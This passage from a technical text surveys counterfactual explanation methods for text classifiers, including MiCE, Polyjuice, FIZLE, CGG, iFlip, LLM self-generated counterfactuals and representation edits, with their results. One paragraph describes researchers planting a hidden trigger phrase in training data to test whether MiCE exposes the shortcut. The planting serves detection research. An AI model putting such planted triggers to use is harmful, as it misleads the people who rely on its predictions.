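MiCE, the method of Ross and colleagues, uses the classifier's gradient only to decide where to edit. A separate language model, T5, serves as the editor and supplies the new words. T5's original training included filling gaps in text, so its suggestions tend to fit the words around them.

Before it can edit, T5 needs further training on texts from the classifier's own field. For each training text, the program measures how sensitive the score $s_y$ of the label $y$ is to each token $j$, by adding up the absolute values of the gradient over the numbers in its embedding:

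$$I_j = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial s_y}{\partial e_{jk}} \right|$$

A token with the gradient (2, −1) gets an importance of 3, and one with (0.2, 0.3) gets 0.5. The program masks the most important tokens, between 20 and 55 per cent of the text, and replaces each unbroken run of them with a numbered gap. It then puts the label at the front of the text and trains T5 to restore the missing words, so T5 learns which words go with which label in a given context. The label can be the correct one from the training data or the classifier's prediction, so people can train an editor without the correct labels.

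To explain a prediction, the program puts the target label at the front instead. Given "label: negative" and a positive film review with its most important words missing, the editor fills the gaps with words that suit a negative review. It produces 15 versions, and the classifier scores each one.

MiCE uses bisection to find how much of the text to mask, starting halfway between 0 and 55 per cent. Masking too little leaves the label unchanged, while masking too much makes the edit larger than necessary. In a review of 200 words, it first masks 27.5 per cent, or 55 words. If one of the 15 versions gets the target label, it next masks half as many, about 28. If none of those versions works, it goes up to 41 words, and if one of those does, down to 34. Four steps narrow the range to about 3.4 percentage points. The result is only approximately the smallest share that works, because the editor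 samples its words at random and might have succeeded at 28 words on another attempt.

If no version flips the label, the program keeps the three with the highest probability of the target label and starts another round from each of them. It stops after three rounds.

### The cost and the results of MiCE

The first round starts from one text, with four masking levels and 15 versions at each, so it produces 1 × 4 × 15 = 60 candidates. Each later round starts from three texts and produces 3 × 4 × 15 = 180. The maximum over three rounds is 60 + 180 + 180 = 420 candidates. Each candidate requires one call to the editor and one to the classifier, for a total of 840 model calls. (Gilo and Markovitch estimate 1,080 calls, counting the first round as if it also started from three texts.) Ross and colleagues report an average of 15 seconds for a film review of about 230 tokens, and they call the amount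 of computation the method's main shortcoming.

The MiCE experiments used film reviews, forum posts on six broad topics, and multiple-choice questions about a passage. The classifiers were versions of RoBERTa, a widely used language model. In the table, "edit size" is the normalized edit distance.

| Version of MiCE | Film reviews: flip rate | Film reviews: edit size | Forum posts: flip rate | Forum posts: edit size |
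|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 0.17 | 99.2% | 0.26 |
| Editor trained on randomly chosen gaps | 100% | 0.26 | 96.8% | 0.38 |
| Editor without further training | 99.5% | 0.36 | 94.1% | 0.42 |

On the multiple-choice questions, the full method flipped 91.5 per cent of the answers with an average edit size of 0.33.

Even an editor that had learned nothing about the labels flipped the classifier's prediction for 99.5 per cent of the film reviews. The search tries so many edits that one nearly always works, so a high flip rate is weak evidence that the edits are good. Training the editor on the words that matter to the classifier mainly makes the edits smaller, by about half for film reviews.

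Some of the edits are informative. In one passage, a man named Mark takes a single flight in a friend's small plane, then jokingly thanks the friend for "those two trips", his first and his last. The classifier answered that Mark had gone up twice. When MiCE changed "trips" to "tricks" and removed the remark about the first and last, the answer became "only once", so the original answer was apparently based on a literal reading of the joke.

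Other edits are fluent but make no sense. To move a post about a baseball stadium to the category that covers atheism, MiCE renamed several teams, which produced "the New York Football Atheists". Yet the average fluency score for forum posts was 0.97, where 1 means the edited text is exactly as predictable to a language model as the original.

Ross and colleagues also compared MiCE with people who had rewritten film reviews to reverse their meaning. On 76 reviews where the human edit also flipped the classifier's prediction, the edits were of similar size, 0.15 for people and 0.18 for MiCE. But MiCE changed only about 30 per cent of the words that the people had changed. This is not necessarily a mistake, since the people were trying to change the review's meaning and MiCE was designed to change the prediction. The classifier may rely on different words from human readers, or each review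 may simply have many counterfactuals.

The method would have difficulty with long notes. The classifiers in these tests accept at most 512 tokens. T5 was originally trained with 15 per cent of the text masked, and Ross and colleagues found that its output tends to break down after the 28th gap. They merge neighboring gaps and keep the usable parts of the output, but a longer text has more gaps at the same masking level. Researchers have nevertheless adapted MiCE to radiology reports.

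### Searching without gradients

MiCE needs the classifier's gradients, so it cannot explain a random forest, which has none, or a commercial classifier that returns only a probability. Gilo and Markovitch's program needs only the probability. It searches through versions of the text, and each step from one version to another is a small edit.

The program can delete a word, insert one, or replace one with a suggestion from a language model trained on texts with the target label. It can also use a list of words unusually common in the target class, and it replaces a word only with one of the same part of speech. For reviews, it can also try opposites, such as "worst" for "best". The program rejects any version that is much less predictable than the original, as measured by a second language model.

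To decide which version to develop next, the program combines the distance from the original, $g$, with a measure of how far the classifier still has to move:

$$F = (1 - w)\, g + w\, h, \qquad h = \max\left(0, \frac{\tau - p}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the target label and $\tau$ is the probability required, usually 0.5. The search continues from the version with the lowest $F$. Suppose version A changes 10 per cent of the text and reaches $p = 0.2$, which gives $h = 0.6$, while version B changes 30 per cent and reaches $p = 0.4$, which gives $h = 0.2$. The first search uses $w = 1$, which ignores distance, so it continues from B and finds some counterfactual quickly. The search then repeats with $w$ halved each time. At $w = 0.25$, A scores 0.225 and B scores 0.275, so the search continues from A, the smaller edit. The user can stop at any time and take the best result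 so far.

For long texts, the program works on one sentence at a time. It chooses sentences by how much removing them raises the probability of the target label. This should help with clinical notes, although a change in one sentence can contradict another.

With Levenshtein distance as the goal, the program made larger edits than MiCE on business reviews and video game reviews (0.45 against 0.32 for video games). Its edits were smaller on film reviews (0.21 against 0.26), and the difference on tweets about airlines was not significant. Without the word banks, its edits grew considerably on all eight datasets, for example from 0.09 to 0.14 on film reviews. Removing the opposites made no significant difference.

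The program always returns a counterfactual, because it starts with the nearest training text that already has the target label. For a clinical note, that text would be another patient's note. It would be valid and realistic, but almost everything in it would differ from the original, so it would reveal little about the prediction. Showing it might also breach the other patient's privacy.

Gilo and Markovitch asked people to rate 50 film reviews and their counterfactuals from 1 to 5 on whether each text was a film review. The originals averaged 3.66 and the counterfactuals 3.33, a difference that was not statistically significant. This test is easy to pass, because a clinical note that contradicts itself is still recognizable as a clinical note.

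### Writing variants without the classifier

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built *Polyjuice* by training GPT-2 on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences to turn a sentence into a variant of it. The user can choose the type of change, such as a negation or an insertion, and mark where it should go. For example, Polyjuice can change "It is great for kids" to "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one". In three tests, raters judged that a native speaker could plausibly have written between 76 and 86 per cent of its output.

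Polyjuice generates variants without using the classifier, so they change the predicted label only by chance. Wu and colleagues intended this, arguing that variants that leave the prediction unchanged are just as informative. In one example, a classifier judged that two questions about how to help a friend with depression had the same meaning. SHAP gave "in depression" a high weight and "friend" a low one. However, replacing "in depression" with "suicidal" in one of the questions left the prediction unchanged, while replacing "friend" with "woman" flipped it.

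Polyjuice uses the classifier afterwards, to pick out the surprising variants. Thirteen graduate students wrongly predicted the classifier's answers to these variants 45 per cent of the time, little better than guessing, even though they had studied it with SHAP and written their own test sentences. Polyjuice can therefore show people things they would have missed, but it is poorly suited to explaining why a particular note got its label. *TIGTEC* (2023) adds that Polyjuice needs pairs of original and altered texts for training, which many classification tasks lack. Wu and colleagues themselves suspect that Polyjuice lacks the specialist knowledge to find the changes that matter in a given field.

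### Five methods compared

In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024), McAleese and Keane tested five methods on the same two classifiers, both versions of BERT. One classifier judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive, and the other whether a sentence answered a question. They ran each method on 1,000 texts per task.

In this test, HotFlip substituted whole words or word pieces. Pope and Fern's CLOSS was used in its simpler version, which does not change the embeddings and uses a language model to propose words that fit the original text. Both methods could change at most 30 per cent of a text. The last two methods, both versions of FIZLE, prompt GPT-4 Turbo, a general-purpose language model. The "guided" version first prompts it to identify the important words. In the table, validity is the flip rate, and lower perplexity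 means more predictable text.

| Method | Film sentences: validity | Film sentences: perplexity | Questions: validity | Questions: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 653 | 88% | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 489 | 99% | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 139 | 39% | 80 |
| FIZLE, simple | 88% | 277 | 42% | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 312 | 26% | 80 |

CLOSS, which uses the classifier's gradients, flipped the most labels on both tasks. The three methods that write text without using the classifier had the lowest perplexity throughout. Polyjuice had low perplexity on film sentences but rewrote them heavily. Its rewrites had an average similarity to the originals of 0.53, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.75 for CLOSS. Filandrianos and colleagues found a higher flip rate for Polyjuice, but it made drastic cuts to the reviews.

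HotFlip flipped far fewer labels than CLOSS on film sentences, which is surprising because it looks for the words with the largest effect. One likely reason is that HotFlip's estimates become unreliable for words far from the original, while CLOSS measures how substitutions work together before choosing among them.

On the question task, GPT-4 Turbo's edits flipped at most 42 per cent of the labels, although the model can certainly determine whether a sentence answers a question. CLOSS flipped 99 per cent and kept an average similarity of 0.95. McAleese and Keane conclude that without gradients one can't always tell which words matter to the classifier. The classifier's label may also often stay the same when the meaning really changes and flip after trivial edits. Testing this would require checking whether each edited sentence still answers its question, which none of the three measures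 does.

The comparison did not include MiCE, and language models have improved a great deal since 2024. A newer model might write better edits, but unless it can test them on the classifier, it still has no direct evidence of what that classifier responds to.

### Edits that mean nothing to a reader

The main objection to all the guided methods is that they may find words that change the classifier's prediction but mean nothing to a reader, like "Tuesday" in the chest pain example. An editor that fits its words to the context avoids some of these meaningless edits, but MiCE's editor still produced the phrase "New York Football Atheists".

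Some evidence suggests that the danger is smaller with words than with pixels or letters. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried HotFlip on a word-level classifier of film reviews, allowing only substitutions likely to preserve the meaning. One or two substitutions flipped just 41 sentences, 2 per cent of those the classifier had got right, so most flips of that classifier would require a visible change in meaning. The rules for substitutions were strict, though, and excluded many harmless edits as well as harmful ones.

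The usual reply, as with adversarial examples, is that even a meaningless edit is a finding about the classifier. Martens and Provost asked whether a counterintuitive explanation reflects on the search method or only on the classifier. They left the question open, but their examples suggest that it reflects only on the classifier. Some of the classifier's apparent errors turned out to be errors in the human labels. The explanation for one page labeled "non-adult" included "explicit", "nudity" and "adults". In other cases, the classifier missed adult pages because it gave too much weight to everyday words such as "blog" and "policy".

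A clearer example came from MiCE, which changed a film's rating from 7/10 to 4/10 and flipped the label to "negative", although the rest of the review was full of praise. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 reviews that MiCE had flipped with very small edits. It had removed ratings such as 10/10 and 8/10 unusually often to make reviews negative, and 4/10 unusually often to make them positive. The classifier had learned to rely on the score and might ignore the rest of the review.

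Ross and colleagues also tested whether MiCE could reveal a flaw they had planted. In a tenth of the training passages for the multiple-choice task, they put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the right answer. The resulting classifier was 84 per cent accurate, the same as the ordinary one, so its accuracy did not reveal the flaw. But 17.2 per cent of MiCE's edits contained the planted phrase. Attribution could not have revealed the phrase in those passages, because it scores only words that are already there. Ross and colleagues give no such figure for the ordinary classifier, so it is unclear how often the editor would have inserted the phrase anyway.

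The reply holds for patterns like these, but it is weaker for a single edit. Suppose a note lies close to the decision boundary, and a harmless rewording has a one per cent chance of flipping its label. If the 420 candidates were independent, the chance that at least one of them would flip it is

$$1 - 0.99^{420} \approx 0.985$$

Real candidate edits resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a long search can find an edit that flips the prediction only because of a small irregularity in the classifier's score.

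Repeating an edit on many texts shows whether its effect is part of a wider pattern. Wu and colleagues did this with a classifier that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used Polyjuice to negate sentences in 895 examples that the classifier had correctly labeled "neither". Adding "not" changed the label to "contradiction" about 43 per cent of the time, whereas putting "no" at the start of a phrase, as in "No woman is looking out the window", did so 92.8 per cent of the time. Some of those new labels may be correct, but a gap that large suggests a pattern in how the classifier handles negation.

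A developer can run such a test and then repair the classifier, but a doctor with one patient's note can't. An edit that replaces "severe" with "Tuesday" doesn't help her decide whether to trust the prediction, even if it accurately shows how the classifier behaves.

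## Counterfactual texts written by language models

A general-purpose language model can write counterfactuals without training for the task. Given a note labeled "high risk" and a request for the smallest change that would make it "low risk", it returns a fluent edited note within seconds. If a separate classifier produced the label, the edit is a guess about what affects that classifier's output. If the language model produced the label itself, it has to predict how it would label the edited note.

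### A single prompt

The two FIZLE prompts in McAleese and Keane's comparison come from *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024). The simple prompt contains the text, the classifier's label, a definition of a counterfactual explanation and an instruction to change the label to the target with minimal edits. In the guided version, the language model first lists the important words, then edits as few of them as possible. Both prompts state that the classifier predicted the label "correctly", and the language model receives no other information from the classifier.

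Bhattacharjee and colleagues used these prompts to explain DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and ran every edited text through it. The table gives their results for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, with edit distance as a share of the longer text's length. The sentence pairs come from SNLI, a dataset for classifying whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

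| Prompt | Film reviews: flip rate | Film reviews: edit distance | News: flip rate | News: edit distance | Sentence pairs: flip rate | Sentence pairs: edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 99.6% | 0.56 | 90.1% | 0.55 | 79.4% | 0.16 |
| Guided | 93.6% | 0.39 | 62.5% | 0.19 | 66.6% | 0.09 |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4o flipped nearly every film review but rewrote more than half of the text. An adversarial attack that replaces single words flipped 79.6 per cent of the reviews with an edit distance of only 0.04. Listing the important words first made GPT-4o's edits smaller but lowered its flip rate. With the older GPT-3.5, this guided prompt flipped more film reviews than the simple one (78.5 per cent against 59.2).

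These flip rates cover only texts that the classifier had labeled correctly. A hospital would have more use for explanations of wrong predictions, but the prompt would be misleading in those cases. Suppose a classifier labels a healthy patient's note "high risk" because of the name of the ward. A language model that treats the label as correct will look for signs of illness to remove, but the note contains none.

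### Supplying the important words

McAleese and Keane recommended combining the language models' fluency with the gradient methods' information about the classifier. *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) tests two ways to do this. CGG uses the classifier's gradients to find the most important quarter of the words and lists them in the prompt, along with one worked example. CGV generates five or ten candidates without such a list, runs the classifier on each, and keeps the one nearest to the original text that gets the target label.

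The classifiers were versions of BERT that were about 90 per cent accurate. The results below compare the version of Llama 3.1 that has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) with MiCE.

| Method | Film reviews: flip rate | Film reviews: tokens changed | Sentence pairs: flip rate | Sentence pairs: tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with one example | 93% | 46.2 | 45% | 5.3 |
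| CGG: important words listed | 94% | 45.4 | 40% | 4.4 |
| CGV: candidates checked | 99% | 34.6 | 84% | 3.7 |
| Both | 100% | 32.7 | 73% | 3.3 |
| MiCE | 100% | 38.5 | 85% | 5.6 |

Checking the candidates helped far more than listing the important words. On sentence pairs, the list even lowered the flip rate, although Llama 3.1 used it. With the list, the language models changed 70 to 75 per cent of the important words, compared with at most 40 per cent without it, but they often deleted a word or replaced it with a synonym. In one pair, the first sentence described a young man "standing" outside a laundromat and the second was "A man is standing". Llama 2 changed the first "standing" to "stands", and the label stayed the same. Nguyen and colleagues add that the words that led to the current label may not be the ones that matter for the target label.

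Some texts must be much harder to flip than others, and the language model tends to fail on them repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 45 per cent chance of flipping the label, ten attempts would succeed 99.7 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 84 per cent. CGV's advantage therefore doesn't come simply from having ten attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that the language models rely on what they have learned about word meanings rather than on the classifier's behavior. The models' counterfactuals flip the label reliably when the classifier is accurate, because an accurate classifier mostly agrees with the ordinary meaning of a text. A language model asked for a low-risk version of a note will describe a healthier patient, and any accurate classifier will usually label that patient "low risk", so the flip shows little beyond the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier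 also relies on the name of the ward, nothing in the request leads the language model to change that name, and the explanation will not reveal the shortcut.

### Returning the classifier's answer

iFlip, the method of Wang, Wang and Feldhus, runs the classifier after each attempt and uses the result in the next prompt. The language model writes a first counterfactual, and the classifier labels it. If it has the target label, the program stops. Otherwise the language model receives the original text, its failed attempt and some feedback, and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

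The feedback can be the classifier's confidence in its label, a list of important words from an attribution method such as SHAP or LIME, or the language model's written criticism of its own attempt. A combined version uses confidence, SHAP and written criticism. For example, the language model may have changed only some of the mentions of a name, and it can point this out in its criticism. It could make the same mistake with a clinical note that mentions heart failure in four places.

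Wang, Wang and Feldhus compared iFlip with FIZLE's simple prompt, CGG and Causal What-Ifs, a method in which the language model revises its own edits without outside feedback. The table shows the results for a BERT classifier when Llama 3.3 70B wrote the texts. Each cell gives the flip rate and, in brackets, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and edited texts.

| Method | Film reviews | News | Sentence pairs: first sentence edited | Sentence pairs: second sentence edited |
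|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 92.4% (0.87) | 41.6% (0.71) | 40.2% (0.90) | 53.4% (0.93) |
| CGG | 88.7% (0.87) | 52.6% (0.69) | 30.7% (0.85) | 27.1% (0.94) |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2% (0.79) | 63.6% (0.46) | 37.2% (0.82) | 42.0% (0.90) |
| iFlip, confidence | 99.6% (0.88) | 89.0% (0.47) | 58.0% (0.76) | 64.2% (0.84) |
| iFlip, written criticism | 99.6% (0.90) | 90.0% (0.53) | 56.6% (0.82) | 68.0% (0.86) |
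| iFlip, combined | 100.0% (0.90) | 97.5% (0.46) | 59.2% (0.86) | 60.2% (0.93) |

iFlip flipped more labels than the other methods on every task. Across all their experiments, Wang, Wang and Feldhus report a relative gain of 78.8 per cent in flip rate for a loss of 4.95 per cent in similarity. That average hides a much larger loss on news, where the similarity of the combined version was about a third lower than FIZLE's. An edited article with a similarity of 0.46 may be closer to a new article than to a small change.

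The first sentences of the pairs remained difficult. Llama 3.3 reached 59.2 per cent at best, and the highest result for any language model was 66.0 per cent, from OLMo 2, which has only 7 billion parameters. The second sentences were easier, which Wang, Wang and Feldhus attribute to their shorter length. Length can't be the whole reason, because film reviews are far longer and nearly all of them flipped. A language model can make a review negative by turning its praise into criticism, which requires no information about the classifier. To flip a sentence pair, it has to change a logical relation between two statements when it may edit only one of them.

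A further experiment with OLMo 2 showed how much the feedback contributed. The last three rows of this table all use the loop.

| Method | News: flip rate | First sentence edited: flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, one attempt | 30.8% | 30.5% |
| Loop without feedback | 74.2% | 50.8% |
| Loop with randomly chosen words | 79.4% | 67.2% |
| Loop with the most important words by SHAP | 80.2% | 58.7% |

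Most of the improvement came from trying again and checking each result. On news, randomly chosen words worked nearly as well as words selected with SHAP, and on sentence pairs they worked better. Averaged over the attribution methods and tasks, pointing to the most important words rather than the least important raised the flip rate by about 1 per cent and made the edits 11 per cent smaller.

iFlip is therefore closer to a guided search than to a language model reporting what it has learned about the classifier. Its counterfactuals are valid, because the classifier has confirmed each flip, but they may contain many unnecessary changes, which the reverting test would remove. Stopping at the first flip also matters. Without that rule, the language model kept editing and sometimes undid its own success.

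In one study, three people rated counterfactuals for ten news items on a scale from 1 to 6. Their overall satisfaction averaged 5.13 for iFlip with written criticism, 2.93 for FIZLE and 2.67 for CGG. Such ratings measure how sensible an edit looks, not how faithful it is.

### Which model must change its label

Whether another model can be used to check the flips, for instance when the classifier is slow or hard to access, depends on the purpose of the counterfactuals. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, point out that an explanation has to flip the prediction of the model being explained, whereas a new training example has to flip the true label. They studied counterfactuals used as training examples, for which a person would be the best judge.

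Five language models wrote counterfactuals for film sentences, news and sentence pairs, and various other models judged whether the label had changed. Ninety people judged a sample of 45 texts for each combination of language model and dataset. For news items that a small Qwen model had rewritten with FIZLE, the judging models rated between 31 and 62 per cent of labels as changed, while people rated 80 per cent as changed. Even the best judges differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average. The judges that agreed best with people came from a different model family than the generator and had not been specially trained on the dataset. Models that had been specially trained on it were the most accurate on ordinary texts but often agreed poorly with people on the counterfactuals.

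People did not always agree either (their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was a moderate 0.55). But the models differed enough that one cannot stand in for another when explaining a prediction. A counterfactual is meant to lie near the decision boundary, and two classifiers that agree on nearly all ordinary notes can still have slightly different boundaries.

A language model makes a particularly poor stand-in for the classifier because it tends to interpret the text as the generator does. Suppose a generator changes "severe heart failure" to "no heart failure", and a second language model labels the edited note "low risk". The hospital's classifier may still label it "high risk" because the note mentions a palliative care team. In that case, using the second model's label would wrongly count the edit as a successful flip and miss the classifier's reliance on the mention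 of palliative care.

### Explaining one's own prediction

Language models increasingly do the classifying themselves. A doctor could paste in a note, get the answer "high risk", and then ask how the note would have to differ for the answer to be "low risk". The model's edited version of the note is a self-generated counterfactual. To test it, the doctor can give it to the same model in a new conversation, where the earlier answer can't influence the new one, and check whether the answer is "low risk".

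Earlier studies had found that language models can usually edit a text so that their own prediction changes, at least when there are only a few labels to choose from. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether these edits were also minimal. Nobody can be certain of finding the nearest counterfactual in free text, so they used short descriptions with two to four features, each with a limited set of values. One task was to predict heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The researchers ran each language model on all 1,936 possible patients, which gave them its complete decision boundary and the nearest counterfactual for every patient. The other tasks were to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and whether a house cost more than $1.5 million.

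They measured distance with Gower's formula, which divides the change in each of the $m$ features by that feature's range and takes the average:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\text{range}_k}$$

The excess distance is how much further a valid counterfactual $z'$ is from the original $z$ than the nearest counterfactual $z_M$:

$$\text{excess} = d(z, z') - d(z, z_M)$$

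For example, suppose blood pressure ranges from 100 to 200, and the prediction for a patient would change if their pressure fell from 150 to 140. With four features, that change has a distance of 0.025. If the language model instead proposes 110, the distance is 0.10 and the excess is 0.075. A patient who saw this explanation would overestimate the change needed by a factor of four.

The researchers tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025 and the most capable of the seven. When simply asked for a counterfactual, o3 always produced one that changed its own prediction, but the average excess distance was 0.50 for heart disease and 0.42 for house prices. When asked to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it gave the largest house the dataset allowed, with 10,000 square feet and five bedrooms, in 46 per cent of cases. This explains little, because a house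 that large would obviously cost more. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9 per cent of the answers were the nearest counterfactual.

The researchers then asked for the smallest possible change and explained how they would measure it. The edits became much smaller, but most were no longer valid. On the income task, the share of valid counterfactuals fell from 97 to 36 per cent on average. Only about 40 per cent of o3's counterfactuals were valid, though these were now very close to minimal, with an average excess of at most 0.02. For heart disease, the models found the nearest counterfactual in 10 to 19 per cent of cases.

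Mayne, Kearns and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the failures. Twenty rewordings of each request to Llama 3.3 gave much the same results. The model's predictions on the income task were also stable, since 91.4 per cent of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic was not the problem for the best models either, as o3 picked the nearest of four houses every time in a separate test.

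The reasoning that DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, wrote before answering suggested a more likely cause. In 30 examples, it compared distances competently but never tried to predict how it would itself label the edited house. It often referred to the decision boundary of some other model. When the researchers instructed it to predict its own answers step by step, its predictions were often wrong, and its share of valid counterfactuals rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

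These tasks use much simpler inputs than clinical notes, so longer texts are unlikely to be easier. The experiment also shows that testing the model can supply the missing information, since the researchers found every nearest counterfactual by running it on all possible inputs. A hospital can't do that with free text, but it can test a few hundred edits, as MiCE does, instead of relying on the first one the model proposes.

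Self-generated counterfactuals may still help as an intermediate step in explaining a label. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had language models name the words that mattered most to their labels, with or without first writing a counterfactual. To test whether those words mattered, they masked them and had the same model fill the gaps to reverse the label. With five words named per film review, Llama 3 reversed the label 72 per cent of the time without counterfactuals and up to 80 per cent with them. GPT-4o did so 68 per cent of the time without them and 70 per cent with them, a difference of two reviews out of 100.

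### Larger models and human reasons

In free text, larger language models are much more likely to write counterfactuals that change their own predictions. Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and sentence pairs. Each doubling in size was associated with an increase of 11.9 percentage points in the flip rate (95 per cent confidence interval 9.2 to 14.7).

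The flip rate levels off in the larger models, which this average doesn't show. With a plain prompt on film reviews, the flip rate of the Llama models rose from 3 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 80 per cent at 8 billion, which is three doublings. Roughly three more doublings, to 70 billion, raised it only to 82 per cent. A flip rate also can't exceed 100 per cent, so the trend is a poor guide to the largest models.

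Kalyvas and colleagues also measured whether the models edited the parts of a text that people consider important. In both datasets, people had marked the passages that justified the correct label. The measure, evidence-supported modification precision (ESMP), is the share of edits that fall inside those passages:

$$\text{ESMP} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of edits inside the marked passages and $FP$ the number outside them. Suppose people marked "dull" and "predictable" in "The movie was dull and predictable". Changing these to "lively" and "surprising" and also changing "movie" to "film" gives an ESMP of 2/3.

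They compared three prompts. The plain prompt supplied the text and its label. The second kept the original question and answer in the conversation when asking for the edit. The third, like FIZLE's guided version, had the model first list the words that caused its label and then change only those. The table shows averages calculated from their results for all ten models on both tasks, beside the results of one large model on film reviews.

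| Prompt | All models: flip rate | All models: ESMP | Qwen 32B, film reviews: flip rate | Qwen 32B, film reviews: ESMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62% | 0.40 | 92.0% | 0.43 |
| Earlier answer kept | 65% | 0.43 | 93.5% | 0.48 |
| Important words first | 63% | 0.46 | 82.4% | 0.60 |

For the Qwen model, listing the reasons first made the edits look considerably more human and flipped fewer predictions. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this prompt lowers faithfulness, but their figures support a narrower claim. Faithfulness was clearly lower than with the prompt that keeps the earlier answer, and for the larger Qwen models on film reviews it was also lower than with the plain prompt. Averaged over all models, listing the reasons first did about as well as the plain prompt. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the flip rate on film reviews from 80 to 94 per cent.

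Even the narrower result shows that edits can come to resemble human reasoning while becoming less able to change the prediction. The marked passages record why people think a review is negative and contain no information about the model. MiCE exposed a classifier that relied on ratings such as 7/10. If the people who marked the reviews had skipped the ratings and marked only the praise, an edit that changed just the rating would have an ESMP of 0, even though it would show exactly what the classifier used. An edit that reworded the praise would score 1 and might leave the label unchanged. Choosing explanations by ESMP would therefore favor those that hide such shortcuts.

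The same doubt applies to the finding that larger models have a higher ESMP. Larger models may base their predictions on the same evidence as people, or they may just be better at producing the edit that a person would make. The reverting test would help distinguish these possibilities by showing whether the flip depended on the edits to the marked words.

### Tests of newer models

The most capable models in the tests of self-generated counterfactuals are o3 and GPT-4.1, both from 2025. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but on a different task. Each of the 18 models answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer in ordinary prose. A second model then predicted how the first would answer for a similar person, with and without reading the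 explanation. The similar people came from real datasets, not from edits written by the tested models, and differed from the original person in at most two features.

The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the second model is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, or 30 per cent. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that language models have some information about their own behavior that an outside observer lacks.

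That result is compatible with the failures of o3. A correct explanation that blood pressure matters will improve an observer's predictions, but a minimal counterfactual has to include the value at which the answer changes. The explanation also led all five predicting models to the wrong answer for 5 to 15 per cent of the questions (7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5). In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was that it would not actively intervene. But it chose to swerve when the men and women swapped places.

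Explanations may help less with medical advice. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, tested older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The explanations helped observers reliably predict the models' news summaries but not their medical suggestions.

Training may improve self-prediction. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues note that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own answers in another conversation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training a model to predict how edits to a prompt change its behavior, using the recorded effects of such edits. Both models trained this way became substantially better at it, including on a type of test that was not part of the training. The study did not have the models write minimal counterfactuals, which would require searching for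 an edit as well as predicting its effect. Better self-prediction could shorten that search by ruling out edits that won't work.

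## Changing the classifier's internal representation instead of the words

All the methods so far search for words that flip the label without spoiling the text. Another approach leaves the note unchanged and edits the numbers that the classifier computes from it. BERT, for example, condenses a text into a list of 768 numbers, its representation, and a final layer turns the representation into a score for each label. One can change only the part of the representation that carries the patient's sex and run the final layer again, without rewriting every pronoun, name and examination finding in the note. The new prediction shows whether the final layer uses that information. Edits to the input can't isolate the final layer's use of it.

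### Switching one concept

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) describes a switch of this kind for grammar, which alters the part of a word's representation that encodes whether the word is inside a relative clause and leaves the rest intact. In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024), Lemberger and Saillenfest switch concepts such as a person's gender.

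The method starts from texts labeled with the value of a concept. If the concept has two values, its direction runs from the average representation of one group to the average of the other. (A concept with three values has two such directions.) The method then splits each representation $h$ into its component in this direction, $h_\parallel$, and the remainder, $h_\perp$. A linear classifier given only $h_\perp$ can't predict the concept better than one that always gives the same answer, although a nonlinear classifier might.

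Deleting $h_\parallel$ would remove the concept. To switch it to the value $z$ instead, Lemberger and Saillenfest replace $h_\parallel$ with what one would expect in a text that has the same $h_\perp$ and the value $z$:

$$h_{z} = h_\perp + \big(W_z h_\perp + b_z\big)$$

A linear regression on the texts with the value $z$ supplies $W_z$ and $b_z$. The final layer then runs on $h_z$.

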